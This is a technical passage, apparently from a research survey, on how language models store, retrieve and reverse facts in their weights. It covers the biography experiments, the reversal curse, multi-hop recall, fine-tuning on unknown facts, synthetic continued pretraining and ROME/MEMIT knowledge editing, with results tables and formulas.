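In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether a model can retrieve the facts stored in its weights. They invented 100,000 people, wrote one biography for each, and trained a model until it could continue the biographies almost perfectly. To teach it how to answer questions, they then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also memorized.

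It answered 9.7% of them correctly. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, accounted for much of this, with 33% correct. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, did not solve the problem. Changing the training text did:

| Training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
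| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, with the questions about the first half mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal vectors as it processed a biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the text leading up to it rather than to the person, so a question that supplied only the person's name didn't retrieve the fact. When the model had trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, the classifier could identify the employer almost perfectly right after the person's name. This fits the tracing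 experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J, in which the early layers add facts about a subject to the vector at the end of its name.

Mixing questions into the training from the start also worked, but the model first learned facts from the questions and only later linked them to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers. Not every biography needs rewording. When they reworded the biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, the model also got better at answering questions about the rest.

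A model can therefore store facts that questions almost never retrieve. In the capacity experiments, models trained on a single wording per person stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, about as much as models trained on varied wording. Questions could retrieve most of what was stored in the models trained on varied wording, but almost none of what was stored in the others.

### Rare facts in real text

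Invented biographies can't show how much real knowledge fits into a model. Real facts are often related. Somebody born in Porto is probably Portuguese, so a model that stores the birthplace needs fewer bits for the nationality. Real facts also vary enormously in how often they appear, and they are mixed in the training text with arguments, jokes and computer code. The capacity experiments also stopped at half a billion parameters, far below the size of today's large models.

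Repetition also matters when models learn from ordinary text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the evidence was causal as well as correlational. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

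Models have grown a lot since then, and the pattern still holds. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether these existed. They fitted the quality of the answers with

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S the number of published works on the topic, and σ a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within each family. The count of published works is only a rough stand-in for how often the training text covers a topic, and a topic with more papers also offers more references to recall, so the formula can't fully separate frequency from the number of facts.

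*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 of these models, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. At a given size, newer models scored no higher than older ones, although small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. In mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token, as the biography experiments suggested. Real facts therefore seem to take up space in the weights, and better training methods haven't reduced the amount they need.

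Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, came to a different conclusion about the best models. They tested each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts in two ways. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing piece. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked questions about it without the article.

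GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and could recall 63% of those it had stored. For the most-visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 85%. Letting models reason before answering recovered between 40% and 65% of the stored facts that they had missed, even though none of the questions needed several steps. Rephrasing the questions made no significant difference, perhaps because the web already describes most of these facts in many ways.

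The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. Seeing a hundred words of the original article may also help a model guess. But scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 got only 83% of its stored facts right even on the questions that ran in the same direction as the article.

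### Capacity, repetition or retrieval

These results disagree less than they appear to. Calderon and colleagues tested facts found in Wikipedia, whereas Li's hardest questions include some about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't answer those reliably.

For encyclopedic facts, total capacity is probably no longer the limit. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold about 2.5 trillion bits if the results for mixtures of experts still applied at that scale. That is more than a hundred times the 18 billion bits in the higher estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks. The best models are limited instead by unreliable retrieval, which they can partly make up for by reasoning before they answer.

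The main limit on storing obscure facts is how rarely they appear in the training data. Capacity still matters because larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact, which is why they can store more obscure ones. But a fact that appears on two or three web pages is far short of the 100 exposures at which models stored even 1 bit per parameter, and adding parameters is an inefficient way to make up the difference. Training on reworded copies of those pages is much more efficient and also makes the fact easier to retrieve, but someone has to know in advance which facts will matter.

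A separate memory wouldn't automatically solve either problem. More slots would add capacity, but if ordinary training has to fill them, a fact may still need many exposures. And if the model computes a slot's address from the surrounding text, it could link a fact to the wrong cue, as it did with the employers. To improve on ordinary weights, a memory would have to store a fact after very few mentions, or let the model retrieve it from any reasonable question.

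## The reversal curse: the same fact in the context window and in the weights

Training on many wordings makes a fact easier to retrieve, but a model can still fail when a question reverses the order in which the fact was stated. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be able to say what Daphne Barrington directed, yet fail to name the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. Models easily answer both questions when the same sentence is in the context window, so comparing the two cases directly tests whether a fact in the weights is as useful as a fact in the prompt.

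### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a unique description, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. For 30 of the celebrities, every training sentence put the name first. For another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and a third group of celebrities appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts hold both ways round. The researchers then asked the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, about the first two groups:

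| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, with the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50% score is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. On reversed questions, the model gave the correct name about the same probability as a random one. The result was the same with larger training sets, other sizes of GPT-3 and a Llama model. For the perfect scores in the last column, the model only had to copy the answer from the prompt.

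A second test used real people. GPT-4 named the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence, since the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training showed the same kind of gap. The likely reason is that web pages name a film star and then the mother far more often than the reverse.

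Those figures are for a 2023 model, and the Tom Cruise example is probably useless as a test now because many articles about the curse give the answer. Newer models show the same fine-tuning result. Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2025, and small Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models in 2026, all scored at or near zero on reversed facts after ordinary fine-tuning. The effect may be hard to see in the largest models because their training text gives most well-known facts in both orders.

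### Why next-token prediction learns one direction

Call the name A and the description B. Leaving out the linking words, the loss on a training sentence that puts the name first is

loss = −log P(A) − log P(B | A)

Training reduces this loss by making the description more likely after the name. The reversed question depends on P(A | B), which isn't in the formula. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step stores information about B in the model's vectors for A. Their suggestion fits the tracing experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J. The step doesn't require the model to also store information about A in its vectors for B.

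Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked this out for a transformer with a single layer. Given a person s and a relation r, their model scores each possible answer y as

score(y) = ½ (W[y, s] + W[y, r])

where W is a table of weights with a row for every answer and a column for every input. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry W[Bob, Alice]. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" needs W[Alice, Bob], which is in a different column. W is the product of two trained matrices, so a change to one entry can spill over into others. But Ma and colleagues prove that the spillover doesn't help. After long training on the forward facts alone, the model gives every possible wife of Bob the same score. The proof holds attention fixed and gives each name a vector unrelated to all the others, so it explains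 how the curse can arise without showing that a larger network must have it.

### Training in both directions

If models fail because they are never trained to predict the name, changing what they have to predict should help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

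Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared three ways of training. One was ordinary next-token prediction. Another put a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out before the full sentence, so that the model could see the description before it had to predict the name. The third hid words and let the model use the text on both sides to fill them in. In each test, the models saw many other facts in both orders, and the researchers asked about facts that they had seen in only one:

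| Test | Next-token prediction | With a blanked copy first | Filling in hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic facts, models trained from scratch | Near 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | Near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |

The final column of the last two rows comes from BERT-Large, a much smaller and older model than the Gemma 3 in the other columns, so the training method alone doesn't explain the differences. In a further experiment that isolated the cause more clearly, accuracy fell to 0% in all three tests when the name that the reversed question asks for was never hidden.

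Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at activity in the feed-forward layers. A fact and its reverse produced very different patterns, and in Gemma a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a change in activity came from switching to the reversed fact or to an unrelated one. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though a more complicated link between them remains possible. If they are right, a fact that works in both directions may take up space in the weights twice.

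Ma and colleagues partly overcame the reversal curse without training on any reversed facts. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples and added sentences that carry no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." Accuracy on "Who is Bob's wife?" rose from zero to about 50%. It was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The added sentences make the model predict "Alice" in answer to a question about a wife, which fits the finding that the model has to predict the name. Predicting the name isn't enough, though, because "The name of Alice is Alice" also makes the model do that, and it didn't work at all. Models trained on it often learned to answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

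A model is sometimes right not to reverse a fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, Valentina Tereshkova was a cosmonaut, but a model shouldn't name her every time someone asks for a cosmonaut.

### The same documents in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made the comparison fairer in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placed the whole set in its context window (one document in eight for the largest sets), where the model had to find the relevant sentence among many.

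The model had to pick the right name from four options in a test on the invented celebrities from the 2023 experiment. With the documents in context, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training. The low score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to learn the facts in reverse.

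Other tests gave less lopsided results:

- With comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", context still beat fine-tuning, but by less. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model much worse at using them in context, so a long prompt full of unfamiliar words is not a perfect store either.
- The researchers also built a small world of 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones but described in invented words. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. If a text says that eagles have wings, for example, it is easier to work out that they are birds.
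- When the model learned only which larger category something belonged to, and had to infer the rest, it did poorly either way.
- A smaller version of Gemini did worse with the documents in context than after fine-tuning on some tests of logical inference.

The researchers then had a language model read the training documents and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from them. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as having the original documents in context, and often better. The new sentences stated only what the originals implied, and this was evidently enough to make facts in ordinary weights far more flexible.

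### Latent learning

In the 1920s and 1930s, psychologists found that rats that had explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty could later go straight to the food or water. They had learned information that was useless to them at the time, which psychologists call latent learning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks mostly lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one example. In their account, training stores a fact in a form suited to the task at hand, but a later task may need it in another form.

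Researchers trained transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts linking 1,000 invented entities, and on the reverse of all but 200 of those facts. The models recalled the 200 facts in the forward direction and could reverse them when they were in the prompt. When the facts were not in the prompt, the models' accuracy on the reversals was close to zero, even though they had seen the other 19,800 facts in both directions.

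Another task used 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns output symbols to 40 input symbols. Some symbols appeared in a codebook's definition but never in the training messages encoded with it. A model could recite the definition, and could encode those symbols when the definition was in the context window, but almost always failed when it wasn't. Encoding uses each pair in the same order as the definition, so reversal doesn't explain the failure. The model had stored the pairs as part of a list to recite and couldn't use them for encoding.

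Models did very well on both tasks when the context window included a relevant training document, among some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help, and neither did training on larger batches. But the models also had to learn how to use the relevant document. When no training example contained both a fact and its reverse, accuracy on the reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document supplied, and about 6% in the equivalent codebook experiment.

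Retrieval helped less in mazes modelled on the rat experiments. Each maze contained 20 objects, including five that agents had passed in training but never had to find. Agents that could retrieve earlier runs through the maze reached these five more often than agents that couldn't, but still failed often. In one version, the researchers had to select earlier runs that started near the agent's current position.

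In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which documents were relevant and chose those. A real system would have to find them, a problem that Lampinen and colleagues say they deliberately left aside. They accept that adding reversals and other inferences to the training data is another solution to the reversal curse.

### Combining two trained facts

Some questions require two stored facts, where the first supplies the subject of the second. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. The training data included 450 examples of such questions about other people, answered with and without written reasoning steps.

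The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly, and usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on 243 new combinations. This may be because the birthplace was stored in an earlier layer than the marriage, in which case the model couldn't use Hay to look up the birthplace. The researchers therefore trained the marriages into the first 12 layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the next 12, but this made almost no difference. Training the model to represent Hay internally partway through the question didn't help either.

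Llama did better in two other arrangements. It could combine the facts without written steps when both were in the prompt, and sometimes when both had appeared in the same training document. It was also right about 20% of the time when one fact was invented and the other came from its original training, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and that language's creator. Balesni and colleagues speculate that a model learns "Hay" as an output in one fact and as an input in the other, and that the two representations don't match. If so, familiar names may cause less trouble because they appeared in both roles many times in training. But the researchers say they can't fully explain why combining an invented fact with a real one works.

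Tests with real facts have a different weakness, because a model may have seen the start of a question and its answer together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out this problem and exclude questions where it could have occurred.

Newer models are much better at combining real facts. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that he tried to make hard to answer by such shortcuts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning:

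| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini are higher because the question was followed by a list of the numbers 1 to 300, which gives the model more tokens to compute with but no information. Without the list, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's scores may be somewhat too high, because Greenblatt couldn't fully switch off its reasoning. With four facts, all the models were at or near chance.

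He also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of the relevant facts in its context window. When the problem and tables were repeated, it combined two or three facts perfectly, and it combined four correctly more than 75% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because matching entries in a table is easier than recalling them, but facts in context were again much easier to use. A model that reasons before answering can write down the first fact and then look up the second, which moves the intermediate result from its weights into its context.

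### Would a separate memory help?

Facts in the weights are less flexible than facts in context, and the codebook experiment suggests that this difference extends well beyond reversal. This gives a new reason for having two learning systems. McClelland, who helped propose the two-system theory in 1995 and co-wrote both Lampinen papers, originally argued that a fast store protects old knowledge from new learning. *Latent learning* argues that the benefit is being able to return to an experience and use it for a purpose nobody had in mind when it was stored.

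But the experiments don't show that transformers need a new component. In *Latent learning*, the store is a collection of ordinary documents, and an ordinary transformer reads them in its context window. Rewriting the training data or changing the training method also reduces the problem, without a separate store. Rewriting requires guessing in advance which questions will come up, whereas retrieval happens after the question is asked but fails if the search finds the wrong document.

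A memory module inside the network might have the same weakness as the weights. Suppose it stores Daphne Barrington's film in a slot that the model finds through her name. A question that starts with the film would lead to a different slot, and next-token training on the original sentence wouldn't train the model to put her name there. A text search doesn't have this problem, because the sentence contains both her name and the film's title, and either one will find it. To show an advantage over ordinary weights, a module would have to answer reversed questions after training on only the same one-directional sentences.

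## Fine-tuning and editing: adding new facts to a finished model

The two standard ways to add a new fact to a finished model's weights are fine-tuning the model on text that states the fact and knowledge editing, which calculates a small change to a few chosen weight matrices. Either can work, but either can also damage knowledge already stored in the model. The critics' case depends partly on whether this damage comes from the transformer's design or from how people have trained and edited it.

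### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were true. They used one Google model, PaLM 2-S, and short questions made from the database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?"

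First they had to find out what the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers drawn at random according to its probabilities, or 170 answers per question in all. They sorted the questions by the results:

| Category | Share of questions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 24% | The most likely answer was right with all ten prompts |
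| Maybe known | 23% | The most likely answer was right with some prompts |
| Weakly known | 17% | The most likely answer was always wrong, but a random draw was sometimes right |
| Unknown | 36% | All 170 answers were wrong |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small part of the unknown ones. Up to that point, leaving out the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy.

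After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and its answers to other questions had become worse. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. By then the model was getting 44% of the highly known test questions wrong, compared with 4% at the peak. A simple formula described most of the variation:

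accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

So learning an unknown fact hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped. The harm spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded something.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. When they replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model declined about four in ten test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, however long they trained it. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from skipping hard questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up study, suggests a second cause: after a model learns new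 facts, the names in the answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

The experiment used only one model, and each new fact came as a single question and answer. In the biography experiments, a single wording was the least effective way to teach a fact.

### How a new fact fades

Fine-tuning repeats a small set of facts many times. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) instead studied what a model learns from seeing a fact only a few times partway through ordinary training. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the training of OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in the same words, and forty appeared ten times in different words.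 The repeats were 100 training steps apart. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases from the passages.

The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank again as training moved on to other text. The share of the gain that survived fell steadily with the logarithm of the time since the last exposure:

change in share retained ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

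Partway through its training, the 7-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of the original gain from sentences repeated word for word each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold. If this trend continued, the gain would disappear after about 100 billion further tokens. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, because the researchers followed the decline for only about 6 billion tokens.

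Three other comparisons bear on the cause:

- Passages in varied wording produced smaller jumps but usually faded more slowly, and both kinds of repetition ended up at a similar level.
- The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one, but a longer-trained version gained no more than an earlier one.
- When the researchers cut the batch, the amount of text in each training step, to a sixteenth of its size, the projected time to complete loss fell to about 3 billion tokens.

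Chang and colleagues conclude that a model must see a fact again before the gain from the last exposure has worn off, or the fact never becomes probable enough for the model to state. This could explain why models recall rare facts poorly. But the study measured probabilities rather than answers, so it doesn't show how many exposures a model needs before it can use a fact.

### Writing more text from the same facts

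If a model needs many varied exposures to a fact and a document supplies only one, a developer can have another model write the rest. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in total. When they trained Llama 3 8B directly on these texts, it did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions about them than it had before. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write about how they relate to one another, two or three at a time, with the original document in its prompt.

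The result was 455 million tokens, 350 times as much text as the originals. Training on it raised Llama's accuracy:

| Model | Documents available when answering? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained on the documents | No | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph | No | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with a document search | Yes | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph, with a document search | Yes | 62.6% |

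GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the documents, so Llama was probably learning what the documents said and not just picking up GPT-4's general knowledge. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of new text. Simply rephrasing the documents helped much less, perhaps because a paraphrase repeats the same connections, while EntiGraph spells out ones that the document only implies.

This is good evidence that ordinary weights can absorb a small collection of documents, but doing so takes a lot of computation. GPT-4 wrote about 1.7 million tokens for each document, which averaged 5,000 tokens, and the trained model still did worse than one that could search the documents. The gains from training and search partly added up, which suggests that knowledge in the weights can help a model even when the right passage is in its context window.

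*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a model to write its own study material. SEAL has Qwen2.5-7B write out implications of a passage, then fine-tunes a small set of added weights on what the model wrote. It tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for writing the kind of material that produced the highest scores.

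| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A 7-billion-parameter model thus learned to write training text that was more useful to it than text from a much stronger model. Finding out which text works is slow, because each trial meant fine-tuning and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five attempts per passage, required 500 trials. The method also needs ready-made questions about the training passages.

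When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to train a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, although it never collapsed completely. They hadn't built anything into the training to prevent this forgetting.

### One edit, step by step

Researchers who edit a model instead assume that they know roughly where it stores a fact and can calculate the change that will replace it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

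To locate the facts, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the intermediate vectors. They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, and restored the saved vectors one at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. At that position the feed-forward layers mattered far more than attention, so they edited a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network.

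ROME treats the second weight matrix of that layer, W, as a memory. An intermediate vector k goes in as the key, and the value Wk comes out. (Here the key is the layer's whole intermediate vector, whereas Geva and colleagues used the word for a single row of the first matrix.) Suppose that someone wants GPT-2 XL to state, falsely, that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edit takes three steps:

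1. **Find the key.** Run the model on 50 short random texts that end with "Pierre Curie", and average the layer's intermediate vectors at the last token of the name. Call the result k\*.
2. **Find the new output.** With all the weights fixed, search for an output vector v\* that makes the model continue "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". A penalty discourages changes to the way it continues "Pierre Curie is a", so that the rest of what it knows about him survives.
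3. **Solve for the weights.** Find the matrix W′ that turns k\* into v\* while changing the layer's other outputs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records which keys ordinary text tends to produce, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. If the input is k\*, the fraction cancels and the output is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, v\* − Wk\*, by an amount

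s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This number is 1 for Pierre Curie's key and close to 0 for keys unlike it. The edit therefore adds one vector to the layer's output, scaled by how closely the current input resembles "Pierre Curie".

Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures. Meng and colleagues tested them on 7,500 cases from CounterFact, the set of true and false answers that they created for this purpose:

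| Measure | What it checks | In the example | Before editing | Fine-tuning one layer | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The original prompt leads to the new answer | Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Generalization | Other wordings do too | His expertise is in medicine | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| Specificity | Similar subjects keep their answers | Robert Millikan is still a physicist | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

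ROME kept nearly all of the original specificity, whereas fine-tuning changed the answers for many similar subjects. These scores are generous because they count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would generate something else.

### Thousands of edits together

ROME was designed for one fact at a time. Most of the same researchers extended it to many facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT and reported that it could handle about 100 times as many edits as other methods. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Within a layer, it looks for the change Δ that minimises

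λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and target outputs of the new facts, while K₀ and V₀ contain keys and outputs that should stay as they are. The two λ's set the balance between learning and preserving. The solution is

Δ = λ₁ R K₁ᵀ (λ₁ K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₂ K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R measures how far the current outputs are from the targets. Unlike ROME, this method doesn't require every new fact to come out exactly right, so it can compromise when two edits conflict. Finding each target takes a short search, and the change can then be computed in a single calculation. Ten thousand edits took about nine hours on GPT-J, or roughly three seconds each, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024).

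### Consequences that don't follow

Changing one association doesn't update everything that depends on it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, which is another instance of the reversal curse. ROME has the same problem because its change takes effect when the input resembles the key for "Tim Cook", and a question that mentions only Apple produces a different key.

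An edited model may state some consequences of a new fact, but it makes them up. After the Pierre Curie edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine". This fits the new claim better than radium would, and it counts towards the edit's consistency, but nobody had supplied it. Meng and colleagues warn that even a successful edit leads a model to guess plausible facts with no basis. It is hard to say what the right answer would be, because the test uses false statements and there are no real facts against which to check their consequences.

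Questions that combine an edited fact with another fact are a fairer test. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing an n-gram table gave nearly three times the accuracy of the best other method tried on MQuAKE, a test of this kind. The other method's accuracy was therefore at most slightly above a third, even though the models could write out their reasoning.

### Damage from one edit after another

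Facts change continually, so a practical editing method has to work on a model it has already edited. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when ROME or MEMIT makes a series of edits to the same model, the model first gets steadily worse at answering questions about neighbouring facts and later breaks down. A single ROME edit could disable the model. MEMIT was more robust, with a much longer period of gradual decline, but some of its edits failed.

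Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, separated the effect of the number of facts from the effect of their order of arrival. They edited Llama 3 8B on CounterFact with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that restricts each change to directions that do not affect protected knowledge. When they applied the edits one at a time, both methods had failed by about 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit much later than MEMIT. When they applied all the edits together, the model still worked after 10,000. The weights could hold the facts, but the usual way of adding them in sequence damaged the model.

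When edits are made one at a time, each starts from weights that earlier edits have already shifted. Liu and colleagues proved upper limits on the size of the edited weights. For methods that don't account for earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. For methods designed to preserve earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, it grows with the logarithm of that number. If all the edits are applied together, the limit doesn't grow with their number. In the team's experiments, the three approaches ranked the same way for actual weight growth, and models whose weights grew sharply also lost general ability.

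Their remedy is to calculate, after every new fact, the change that MEMIT would have made to the original weights if all the facts had arrived together. For t facts, that change is

Δₜ = BₜAₜ⁻¹

Aₜ = λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ + λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ)

Bₜ = λ₁(r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rₜkₜᵀ)

where rᵢ is the difference between the target for fact i and the original layer's output. A new fact adds one term to each sum, so the editor doesn't have to store a growing list of old facts. In Qwen3-8B, most scores declined only slowly between 1,000 and 10,000 edits:

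| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| Generalization | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Specificity | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU test) | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

ZsRE is an older test made from ordinary questions and answers. The method matches simultaneous editing exactly only when the edited layers don't affect one another's targets, but it also worked well when they did.

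### Lower scores on harder tests

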